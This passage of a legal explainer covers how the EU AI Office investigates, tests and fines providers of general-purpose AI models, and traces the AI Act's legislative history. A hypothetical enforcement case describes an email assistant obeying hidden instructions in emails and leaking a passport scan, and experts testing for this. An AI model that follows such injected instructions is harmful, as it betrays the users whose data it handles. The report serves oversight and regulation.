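# The EU AI Office's powers to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models

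## What the AI Act requires of model providers and who enforces it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its articles concern particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and national authorities in the member states do most of the enforcement of those articles. Chapter V places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind products like ChatGPT. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce that chapter, which it does through one of its departments, the AI Office. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this split a "hybrid enforcement model".

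Providers have had to meet the Chapter V duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Models, systems and providers

The Act sets different rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is a working product that combines a model with whatever else people need to use it, at minimum an interface. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model that writes its answers is a model. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on the same GPT model has made a second system but no new model. The provider of a system and the provider of its model can therefore be different companies, each with its own duties. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, lists this separation among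 its key points for clients.

The bank in that example is a "downstream provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the term to also include a company that builds a system on its own model, so OpenAI is both the provider of its GPT models and the downstream provider of ChatGPT.

Under the same article, a model counts as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. These criteria are open to interpretation, so the Commission added a computation threshold in its guidelines of July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, abbreviated FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This is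 roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, on a large dataset. The test is only indicative, so a model above the threshold can fall outside the definition if it lacks generality, and a capable model below it can still qualify. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading until the Court corrects it.

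A model with systemic risk is a general-purpose model in the most capable class. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since capabilities are hard to establish from outside, the Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take just under twelve days to perform that much computation.

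A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, despite the computation used to train it, does not match the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the argument is under review. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it notifies the provider. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

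The definition shifts as the best models improve, but the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it, which creates some tension. A model trained with just over that amount falls further behind the best models, yet its provider must still notify the Commission and argue for an exemption. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical developments make that necessary.

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Most companies that adapt another company's model are not providers. Under the Commission's interpretation, they become providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the adaptation would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Even then, the adapter only has to document the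 modification and the new training data, and can leave documentation of the rest of the model to the original provider.

### Placing a model on the EU market

The duties apply to a company when it places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. Almost any form of supply counts, including a download or access through a cloud service, an app, or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model).

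The AI Act also applies regardless of where a company is based. An American developer has the full duties of a provider if it offers its model to customers in the EU, but not if it stays out of the EU market. It is unsettled whether the Act covers a developer that sells its model only outside the EU if another firm builds a system on the model there and then sells that system in Europe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, thinks the model's developer could well be covered. Its guide to the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu cites recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which extends Chapter V to models that form part of a system. Neither the Commission nor a court has confirmed this reading.

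The rules apply even if a company offers its model only inside its own product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and then markets that system or puts it into service. The exception applies only if the provider uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model is not one with systemic risk. Developers of the most capable models therefore cannot rely on it. They may have more use for a separate exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model, which covers models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The limits of that exclusion came into dispute in 2026.

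### Duties of every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53* contains four main duties for providers. The first is to keep technical documentation on the model and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, the training process and data, the testing and its results, and the computing resources and energy used. A national authority that needs the documentation for its own supervisory work can ask the AI Office to request it.

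Model providers must also give a separate set of documents to downstream providers, without waiting for a request. These describe the tasks the model is meant for, the uses its provider permits, the formats of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The documents are meant to help downstream providers meet their own duties under the Act. A company that builds a recruitment tool, for example, can hardly do so without knowing where the underlying model tends to fail. The model provider may still protect its trade secrets.

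The remaining two duties concern training material. EU copyright law lets rights holders opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis that model training relies on. Each provider must have a policy for finding and respecting those opt-outs. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. This summary is the only document that Article 53 requires the provider to make public.

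Paragraph 3 of the same article adds a general duty to cooperate with the Commission and the national authorities. Breaching this duty may lead to a fine, because the Act allows fines for infringing its "relevant provisions" without listing them. artificialintelligenceact.eu argues that the phrase very probably covers procedural duties, such as cooperation and notification, as well as duties about the model itself. That reading is plausible given the wording, but it is untested.

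Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market, which gives the AI Office a contact there. According to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, a representative with reason to think that the provider is breaching its obligations must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

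Providers of open-source models need not keep the technical file, write the documentation for downstream providers or appoint a representative, but they must still provide the copyright policy and the public summary. To qualify, a provider has to release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and has to publish its parameters together with information on its architecture and use. The European Commission adds that the provider must not monetise the model. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

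### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

These obligations begin with notification under Article 52. The provider must tell the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once a model meets the 10^25 threshold or once it becomes known that it will. A developer planning a very large training run usually knows beforehand how much computation it will use, so the Commission can learn of a model before it is finished.

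*Article 55* adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from developing, selling or using the model. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

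The duty to report serious incidents falls on the provider of the *model*, but Article 3 defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI *system*, which the model provider may have had no part in building. The failure must lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

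According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, providers can show that they meet Articles 53 and 55 by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, and a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of complying.

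### The Commission and its AI Office

Article 88, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce Chapter V, so an Irish or French authority cannot fine OpenAI for a missing training summary. A market surveillance authority (a national body that enforces product rules, including the AI Act's rules on systems) can ask the Commission to use its powers when the authority needs that help for its own work. The AI Office can also open an investigation on its own initiative, and downstream providers can complain to it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, enforcement is centralised to make the best use of expertise gathered at EU level. Lawmakers made this choice only during the negotiations of 2021 to 2024.

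The same article obliges the Commission to entrust the work to the AI Office. The AI Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, not an independent agency with its own legal personality like the European Medicines Agency. Article 3 defines it as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the AI Office in the Act as a reference to the Commission. AI Office staff may run the investigation and test the model, but the Commission makes any binding decision. Formally, the AI Office has none of the separation that an independent agency would have from the Commission's other work, including trade and industrial policy.

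The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It widened the AI Office's remit over AI systems but did not change Article 88, the duties in Articles 52 to 55, or the Commission's four powers to enforce those duties, which are set out in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
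|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information from a provider |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it, with access through APIs or other technical means, including source code |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

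## 2021 to 2024: how enforcement over models went to the Commission

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models. The proposal treated AI as a product safety issue. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as one for screening job applicants, a company would have to meet a list of requirements. National authorities would police the market, much as they do for toys and machinery. Each member state would have to designate these authorities, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the proposal.

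The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) prints the Commission's original 2021 wording next to Parliament's amendments. Under the original, a market surveillance authority would have full access to the data used to train, validate and test a system, including through an API. It could also demand the source code if it needed it to check a high-risk system. If a system broke the rules, the authority could order the company to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. It could give similar orders for a system that complied with the rules but still endangered people's health, safety or rights.

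Member states would write their own penalty rules, within the Act's ceilings. The highest fine, for banned practices and poor data governance, was €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Most other breaches carried fines of up to €20 million or 4%.

The Commission gave itself a small role in individual cases, with no power to investigate or fine companies. If one country restricted a system and another objected within three months, the Commission would have nine months from the original notice to decide whether the restriction was justified. It would also chair an advisory board of national authorities.

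### The Council's position of December 2022

Ministers from the member states agreed their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022). Their ambassadors had settled the text on 18 November, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

The text covered general-purpose AI *systems* but set no separate duties for the models inside them. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had specified how in an implementing act. Implementing acts are secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under the member states' control. The Council chose this type of act so that governments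 would "keep the final say".

The Council left enforcement with national authorities but wanted the Commission to give them technical help. The Commission would designate EU testing facilities to advise them and create a central pool of independent experts, a forerunner of the scientific panel that can now send qualified alerts. Anyone who suspected an infringement could complain to a market surveillance authority. The Council also wanted lower ceilings on fines for small companies and start-ups, and four more criteria for setting the amount of a fine.

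The Council also wanted the advisory board to be more autonomous. Under the 2021 draft, the board needed the Commission's consent even for its own rules of procedure. Governments were therefore trying to limit the Commission's influence a year before they considered having it enforce the rules for models.

BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, objected even to this indirect regulation. It argued that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's focus on risky uses. It predicted that Europe would lose access to systems that used such AI in high-risk areas, and it asked for an impact assessment first.

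### Parliament's position of June 2023

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. ChatGPT had been available for half a year by then, and Parliament proposed duties for the models themselves, which it called foundation models.

Under Parliament's text, a provider would have had to show, before releasing a foundation model, that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to vet its training data, test the model with help from independent experts, and register it in a public EU database. These duties covered every foundation model, including open-source ones, and Parliament did not create a separate class for the most capable models.

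Parliament also proposed an AI Office, but unlike today's, it would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality. Each national authority would have one vote on its management board, where the Commission would have a seat but no vote. The office's executive director could not take instructions from any government or other body.

This independent office would have had almost no power over companies. It would have monitored foundation models, held regular talks with their developers and kept a record of large training runs. It could have coordinated a joint investigation into a widespread infringement, or one likely to affect at least 45 million people in more than one country, but the powers of investigation would "remain within the competence of the national supervisory authorities".

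Parliament did want those authorities to have stronger powers over high-risk systems, including unannounced inspections and the right to take samples for reverse engineering. It replaced access to source code with access, as a last resort, to the trained model and its parameters. For foundation models, it simply extended the scope of the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which already lets national authorities demand documents, inspect premises and order products off the market.

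A provider could face a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for breaching the foundation-model rules, less than the €40 million or 7% that Parliament wanted for banned practices.

Parliament's plan was weak in cross-border cases. The authority of the country where the infringement took place would lead, and the authorities involved would try to reach a consensus. This works reasonably well for a faulty system in one Spanish hospital, but a company that releases a model online supplies it in all 27 member states at once, so an infringement could have taken place in any of them. Parliament seems to have had some doubts, since its text suggested considering a full AI agency if the office could not ensure consistent application and efficient cross-border enforcement.

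### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, when negotiations between Parliament and the Council were well advanced, the three largest member states objected to statutory rules for foundation models. They did so in a non-paper, an informal negotiating document. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that they rejected "untested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for an interim period. Their main argument, according to a Reuters report cited by TechInformed, was that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself.

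France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to publish technical data sheets covering their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, they also wanted a European body to take charge of AI governance and draw up guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the scheme, though called mandatory, would carry no penalties at first.

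The paper thus objected to binding duties but was compatible with a central body. France and Germany each had a young company building such models, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and both had pressed for lighter rules. A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google. On the other side, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November with concerns about relying on codes.

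The three governments had a good deal of leverage because they needed only one more government to block the Act. A blocking minority in the Council requires at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, and their three countries hold nearly half of it.

### The compromise of November and December 2023

Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, offered a compromise on 28 November. Its note to the member states' ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), kept binding duties for models. The presidency argued that these duties "would require a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". An AI Office inside the Commission would supervise models, and national authorities would keep their role in overseeing AI systems.

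The compromise kept codes but added legal duties. A provider could use an approved code to show that it met those duties, much as it can today. The presidency said it had taken the latest feedback from governments into account, and keeping the codes was probably part of its answer to the three-country paper.

Much of the draft is recognisable in today's Act, including the duty to cooperate with the Commission, the two-week deadline for notification and the provider's right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Other parts changed, including the computation threshold for the most capable models, which the presidency had set at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the present one. A model would also have qualified as one of the most capable if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Every provider would have had to evaluate its model, a duty that now applies only to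 providers of models with systemic risk.

The draft definition of a general-purpose model also stated that research, development and prototyping "preceding the release on the market are not covered". The Council had already excluded AI systems used solely for research and development in 2022. The November draft excluded the activities themselves, whereas the final Act excludes models used for them. Neither wording makes clear what happens if a developer's tests of an unreleased model cause harm outside the company.

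The presidency's explanation to the ambassadors gave no figure for fines. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The final text gave the Commission its present four powers over model providers. It capped fines at 3%, halfway between the 2% Parliament had proposed for foundation models and the 4% the Commission had proposed in 2021 for ordinary breaches.

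The Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, before Parliament approved the Act in March and the Council did so in May. The office took the name Parliament had proposed, but it was not the independent body Parliament had wanted.

### Arguments about a central enforcer

The presidency argued that an office inside the Commission would make the most effective use of resources and have strong links with scientists. It said the office would also become an international reference point, as the first body in the world able to enforce rules on general-purpose models.

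The argument about resources is the strongest of these. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and each sells much the same model across the EU. If every country enforced the rules separately, 27 authorities would need scarce and expensive staff to test the same handful of models. Parliament and the Council had both already accepted part of this argument when they proposed shared pools of experts.

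Experience with data protection was another argument for a central enforcer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator therefore became responsible for many of the largest American technology companies, and critics complained for years that it was slow and lenient. The presidency did not make this argument in its explanation to the ambassadors, which described national market surveillance of AI systems as "well-functioning".

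The burden on European developers is a stronger argument against the rules themselves than against central enforcement. If the rules are binding, a small company is better off dealing with one authority than with several that may disagree.

The objection that the Commission is a political enforcer is harder to answer, because its work on trade and industry may give it reasons to spare or pursue a company that are unrelated to the company's model. The office Parliament proposed would have been better insulated from such pressure, but it could not have fined anyone. None of the negotiating positions combined independence with the power to fine. Combining them was difficult partly because EU case law limits how much discretion lawmakers can delegate to an agency. Placing the office inside the Commission avoided that problem and was quicker than building a new institution.

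### Product-safety law and competition law

When the negotiators moved enforcement to the Commission, they kept much of the product-safety law in the 2021 draft. Duties still begin when a company places a product on the market. The power to order a withdrawal or recall also comes from product-safety law, and the Commission had already proposed giving national authorities access through APIs and access to source code.

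The procedure around these powers looks more like EU competition law, under which the Commission has investigated and fined companies for decades. In both, the Commission sends formal requests for information and can penalise misleading answers. It can make a company's commitments binding, and it must set out its case before imposing a fine, which the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase. But the 2024 text does not give the Commission the power it has in cartel cases to search a company's offices.

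Product-safety law covers goods on the market, while competition law covers what companies do, so combining them leaves it unclear how far the Commission can look into a developer's conduct before a model's release. Recall is also hard to apply to software. A provider can switch off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

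Fault raises a similar problem. Under product-safety law, an authority can act against a dangerous product even if its maker has followed every rule. Competition law allows a fine only if a company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the AI Act sets the same condition for fining model providers. A provider could therefore have to change a lawfully developed model even though it could not be fined.

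Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the procedural rights in the market surveillance regulation, including the right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days to respond before an authority takes a measure. Lawmakers wrote those rights for disputes over products. A case that could cost a company 3% of its worldwide turnover needs more detailed rules on evidence, deadlines and access to the file, which the Act left the Commission to write later.

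## The 2024 text: demanding information and testing models

Before the Commission uses its powers under Articles 91 and 92, someone has to notice a problem. The AI Office may find it through its own monitoring, a downstream provider may complain, a national authority may make a request, or the scientific panel may issue a qualified alert.

### What can set off an inquiry

Article 89(1) allows the AI Office to take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers' compliance, including whether they follow approved codes of practice (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 89*). This broad wording presumably lets staff read a provider's published safety reports or try a model through an ordinary customer account.

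In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus on whether companies that sign the code of practice keep to it, and that they would benefit from "increased trust". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, outsiders who report breaches may therefore become important. That seems right, since several leading developers have signed the code.

A downstream provider's complaint under Article 89(2) must give a point of contact for the model's provider, describe the facts, and explain which provisions the complainant believes the provider infringed and why. The Commission published a form for this in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), complainants must show that they qualify as downstream providers, and they can complain only about infringements of Articles 53 to 55.

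Complainants must also give their names. The Commission promises confidentiality, but according to *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, in the trade publication PPC Land, the accused provider can get access to the file when it exercises its rights of defence. The same article reports that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it. A small company that depends on one supplier's model may well decide not to complain. People who work with a provider can use a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool.

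The Act sets no deadline for dealing with a complaint and does not oblige the AI Office to investigate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the procedural regulation of July 2026, adds one right for complainants. If a complaint led the Commission to open fining proceedings, the Commission must let the complainant comment before closing them without imposing a fine.

Members of the public have no direct way to complain to the Commission about a model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about an infringement of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu points out that its wording does not limit such complaints to AI systems. A citizen might therefore be able to complain about a model to a national authority, which could then turn to the Commission,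 but nobody has yet confirmed this reading.

Article 88(2) requires a national authority's request to be "necessary and proportionate" for its own work. An authority investigating a recruitment tool might make one if it suspects that the fault lies in the underlying model. If it only needs information, the 2024 wording of Article 75 gives it a stronger right than Article 88(2), which sets no deadline. When an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, despite all appropriate efforts to get it, the AI Office must within 30 days supply the information that the Office considers relevant.

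### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work in universities. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, and the members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. During their terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

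According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. An alert about classification could expose a developer that has failed to notify the Commission of a very large training run. It could also concern a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold that is as capable as those above it. Any alert must give reasons, describe the facts and include a contact point for the provider.

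The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but issuing it requires the votes of a simple majority of the whole panel, which currently has 31 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. This deadline is a fairly weak constraint because the two weeks start only when the AI Office receives a complete alert, and if it asks for more information, the alert is not complete until the panel supplies it. artificialintelligenceact.eu nevertheless considers the deadline a particular strength of the procedure.

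The office also does not have to act on an alert. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after receiving one. Mishcon's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, describes alerts that would "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital cannot turn that discretion into a duty. Before acting on an alert, the AI Office must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives and can give its own opinion on the alert. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

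The panel's main weakness is that it cannot demand documents from a provider. Under Article 91(3), it must ask the Commission to do so. A rapporteur, a member appointed to lead a particular task, must make the request with the backing of at least a third of the panel. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office can refuse, for instance if it considers the request disproportionate.

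Even if the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and two other contributors may see the provider's documents. At least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would therefore be voting on evidence they had not seen. The panel can also gather evidence at hearings, which the chair may request if at least three members want one. But the conclusions are public, and companies are unlikely to reveal much there.

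The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions that meeting but no qualified alert.

### Article 91: demanding information

The Commission can ask for any documentation the provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55. For a model with systemic risk, this covers a detailed account of how the provider evaluated the model, including the criteria, metrics and results. Where applicable, the provider must also describe its adversarial testing and how it adapted the model, for example through further training. These requirements are in Annex XI of the Act, as reproduced in *EU AI Act* (2024) from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

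The European Commission says it can also demand "any additional information" that it needs to assess compliance. The most useful evidence may not be in the technical file. The Commission could use this power to ask for internal test results or a list of incidents that customers have reported. It would also need the power for most open-source models, whose providers do not have to keep a technical file.

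The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it formally requests information, but it does not have to. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum or maximum time for replying, so the Commission can give a provider a few days or several months, provided that this is proportionate.

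The provider or its representative must answer. For a company, this means the people authorised to represent it by law or by its own statutes, such as its directors. A lawyer with the proper authority may answer for the company, but the company remains fully responsible and can still be fined if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, but Article 91 does not say whether the provider is liable for information the representative supplies. It probably is, because the representative acts under the provider's mandate and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine model providers. The representative must also keep a copy of the technical documentation available for ten years after the model's release, so the Commission can get the file from someone inside the EU.

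Article 91 applies only to the provider of the model. The Commission cannot use it to make a cloud company, an outside testing firm or a customer answer questions, though any of them may volunteer information.

### Article 92: testing a model

The European Commission can test a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also test models with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at EU level. Article 92 permits this "in particular" after a qualified alert about a concrete risk, so an alert is a typical reason to investigate but not a condition.

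In either case the AI Office must first consult the Board. Consultation gives the member states a chance to object but no veto.

The AI Office can run the tests itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel. The experts need relevant technical expertise and must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the one under investigation. The independence requirement may be hard to meet, because many people with experience of testing the most advanced models got it by working for developers. A panel member who takes on an evaluation may have to hand over a panel task if the two roles conflict. The procedural regulation later added rules on how the Commission chooses its experts.

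The Act allows the Commission to request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Through an API, testers can send the model inputs and study its outputs, much as a paying customer does. With the source code, they can read the programs that train and run the model. But a model's abilities depend mainly on its parameters, so testers can't work out what it can do by reading the code.

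Article 92 does not mention parameters, but the Commission explicitly included them when it wrote the procedural regulation. Before that, a provider might have argued that lawmakers left them out of Article 92 deliberately, because Annex VII allows an independent certification body to obtain the trained model behind a high-risk AI system, "including its relevant parameters". The phrase "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92 makes that argument weak.

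A request for access to a model must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing. Before sending one, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

### From documents to testing

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 164* mentions information requests before evaluations, but does not make one depend on the other. That condition comes from Article 92, and it applies only when the Commission is checking compliance. It must then use Article 91 first and can test the model only if the answers leave the question open.

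The Act does not define "insufficient". The word clearly covers a provider that withholds documents. It should also cover a complete and honest file that cannot settle the matter, because otherwise a provider could prevent testing by sending more documents. Annex VII is much stricter, requiring the certification body to exhaust "all other reasonable means" before it gets the trained model. Article 92 does not repeat that condition, which suggests that lawmakers wanted the Commission to be able to move faster.

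When the Commission is investigating systemic risk, it can test a model without requesting documents first. It could also do this with a model below the computation threshold, after designating it as a model with systemic risk. It will probably still request some documents, since testers can work faster if they know what the developer has already tried.

A hypothetical case shows how the articles apply together. Suppose a Dutch company sells an assistant that reads customers' emails and books their travel. It runs on an American developer's model, which has systemic risk. The developer tells downstream providers in its documentation that the model ignores instructions hidden in emails. After an update, however, the assistant starts following them and forwards one customer's passport scan to a stranger.

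The Dutch company complains under Article 89(2) and encloses its logs. It alleges that the documentation is wrong, contrary to Article 53(1)(b), and that the developer did not test the update properly, contrary to Article 55(1)(a). The AI Office compares the complaint with what it has learned from monitoring under Article 89(1). In a structured dialogue under Article 91(2), the developer insists that it tested the update.

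The Commission now sends a request for information under Article 91(1), with the details that Article 91(4) requires. It asks for the test report and a list of similar incidents. A law firm replies on the developer's behalf, as Article 91(5) allows. The firm discloses that the report covers only the version before the update and that the developer has no record of a later test.

The missing record may be enough to show that the developer broke its duty to conduct and document adversarial testing. But the Commission still does not know how easily the new version can be fooled, so it cannot tell whether the documentation is wrong or the Dutch company was unlucky. The AI Office consults the Board and begins an evaluation under Article 92(1)(a) because the information it has is insufficient. It could have used Article 92(1)(b) as soon as the complaint arrived to investigate a systemic risk. One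 leaked passport scan would hardly justify that, but the same weakness in thousands of products might.

The Commission appoints two outside experts under Article 92(2) and requests API access to both versions under Article 92(3), giving the reasons and deadline that Article 92(4) requires. The experts send each version the same thousand emails containing hidden instructions. If the old version follows the instructions in 12 emails and the new one does so in 240, the documentation is wrong for the version on sale.

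If the model did not have systemic risk, Article 55 would not apply, so the Dutch company could complain only about the documentation. The experts could still run the same test, but only after the Commission had tried to settle the matter by requesting information.

### What documents can and cannot show

In the hypothetical case, the documents showed that the developer had not recorded any test of the update, which no test of the model could have shown. Documents are also the best evidence of where the training data came from, how much computation the training used and what the staff knew about a danger before release. Some duties consist of producing a document, such as a published summary of the training data, and if a provider has not published one, the Commission can find a breach without testing anything.

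Documents are weaker evidence of how a model behaves, because the developer decides which tests to run and how to describe the results. An honest report can still mislead if the tests were too easy or if the developer has since changed the model. Fines for misleading answers discourage lying, but the Commission cannot obtain results from tests that nobody ran. The Commission must also specify what it wants, which is difficult if it does not know that a worrying internal result exists. It can make broad requests, such as asking for every test of a model's hacking abilities, but it may still need a whistleblower to tell it what to ask for.

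Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use game theory to study what companies do when the regulator depends on evidence that they partly control. In their analysis, an AI company chooses how open to be to scrutiny and how much to do to prevent harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the product. The company's expected penalty is

λF × q × (p + Δ)

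where λF is the scale of the penalty and q is the probability of harm. The term p is the probability that the company's openness and the customer's monitoring produce usable evidence, and Δ is the additional exposure from independent audits. Openness costs money and raises p, so the company offers only as much as it needs to make a sale. It reduces harm only as far as the expected penalty makes worthwhile. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance" when the company meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

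In the worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the company does nothing. When there are no independent audits and customers find it hard to switch suppliers, the company reduces that probability only to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, because customers then have more reason to monitor the product. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. On the same assumptions, the audits would achieve this even without easier switching, because they make the expected penalty large enough on their own.

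These numbers are illustrative, since Burnat and Davidson chose the parameters rather than measuring them. The penalty in their equation also depends on the probability of harm, whereas the AI Act allows fines for missing or false documents even if no harm occurs. But their argument about incentives is convincing and is a good reason to have Article 92, which lets the Commission produce evidence that the provider does not control. It also implies that the power will change providers' behaviour only if they think the Commission is likely to use it.

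Testing has limits too. Burnat and Davidson cite a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, who concluded that access through an API is not enough for a rigorous audit and that auditors also need the parameters, training data and evaluation logs. Rare behaviour is hard to find with any kind of access. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses. A thousand independent trials would miss it about 90% of the time, but with a million uses a day it would happen about a hundred times daily. The provider's incident records would then be better evidence than the Commission's test, and the Commission would have to get them through Article 91.

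## The 2024 text: corrective measures, market restriction and recall

When documents or tests reveal a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to fix it or to take the model off the market. The Commission can do this without opening a fining case, as the European Commission confirmed in its procedural regulation of July 2026. Under Article 93(1), where "necessary and appropriate", it may ask a provider to:

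- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (point (a));
- mitigate a systemic risk at EU level, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it (point (b));
- restrict the supply of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it (point (c)).

### Compliance measures and the omission of Article 55

Point (a) covers the duties that apply to providers generally. The Commission can use it without first testing the model, for example if a provider has not published a summary of its training data or has no authorised representative in the EU.

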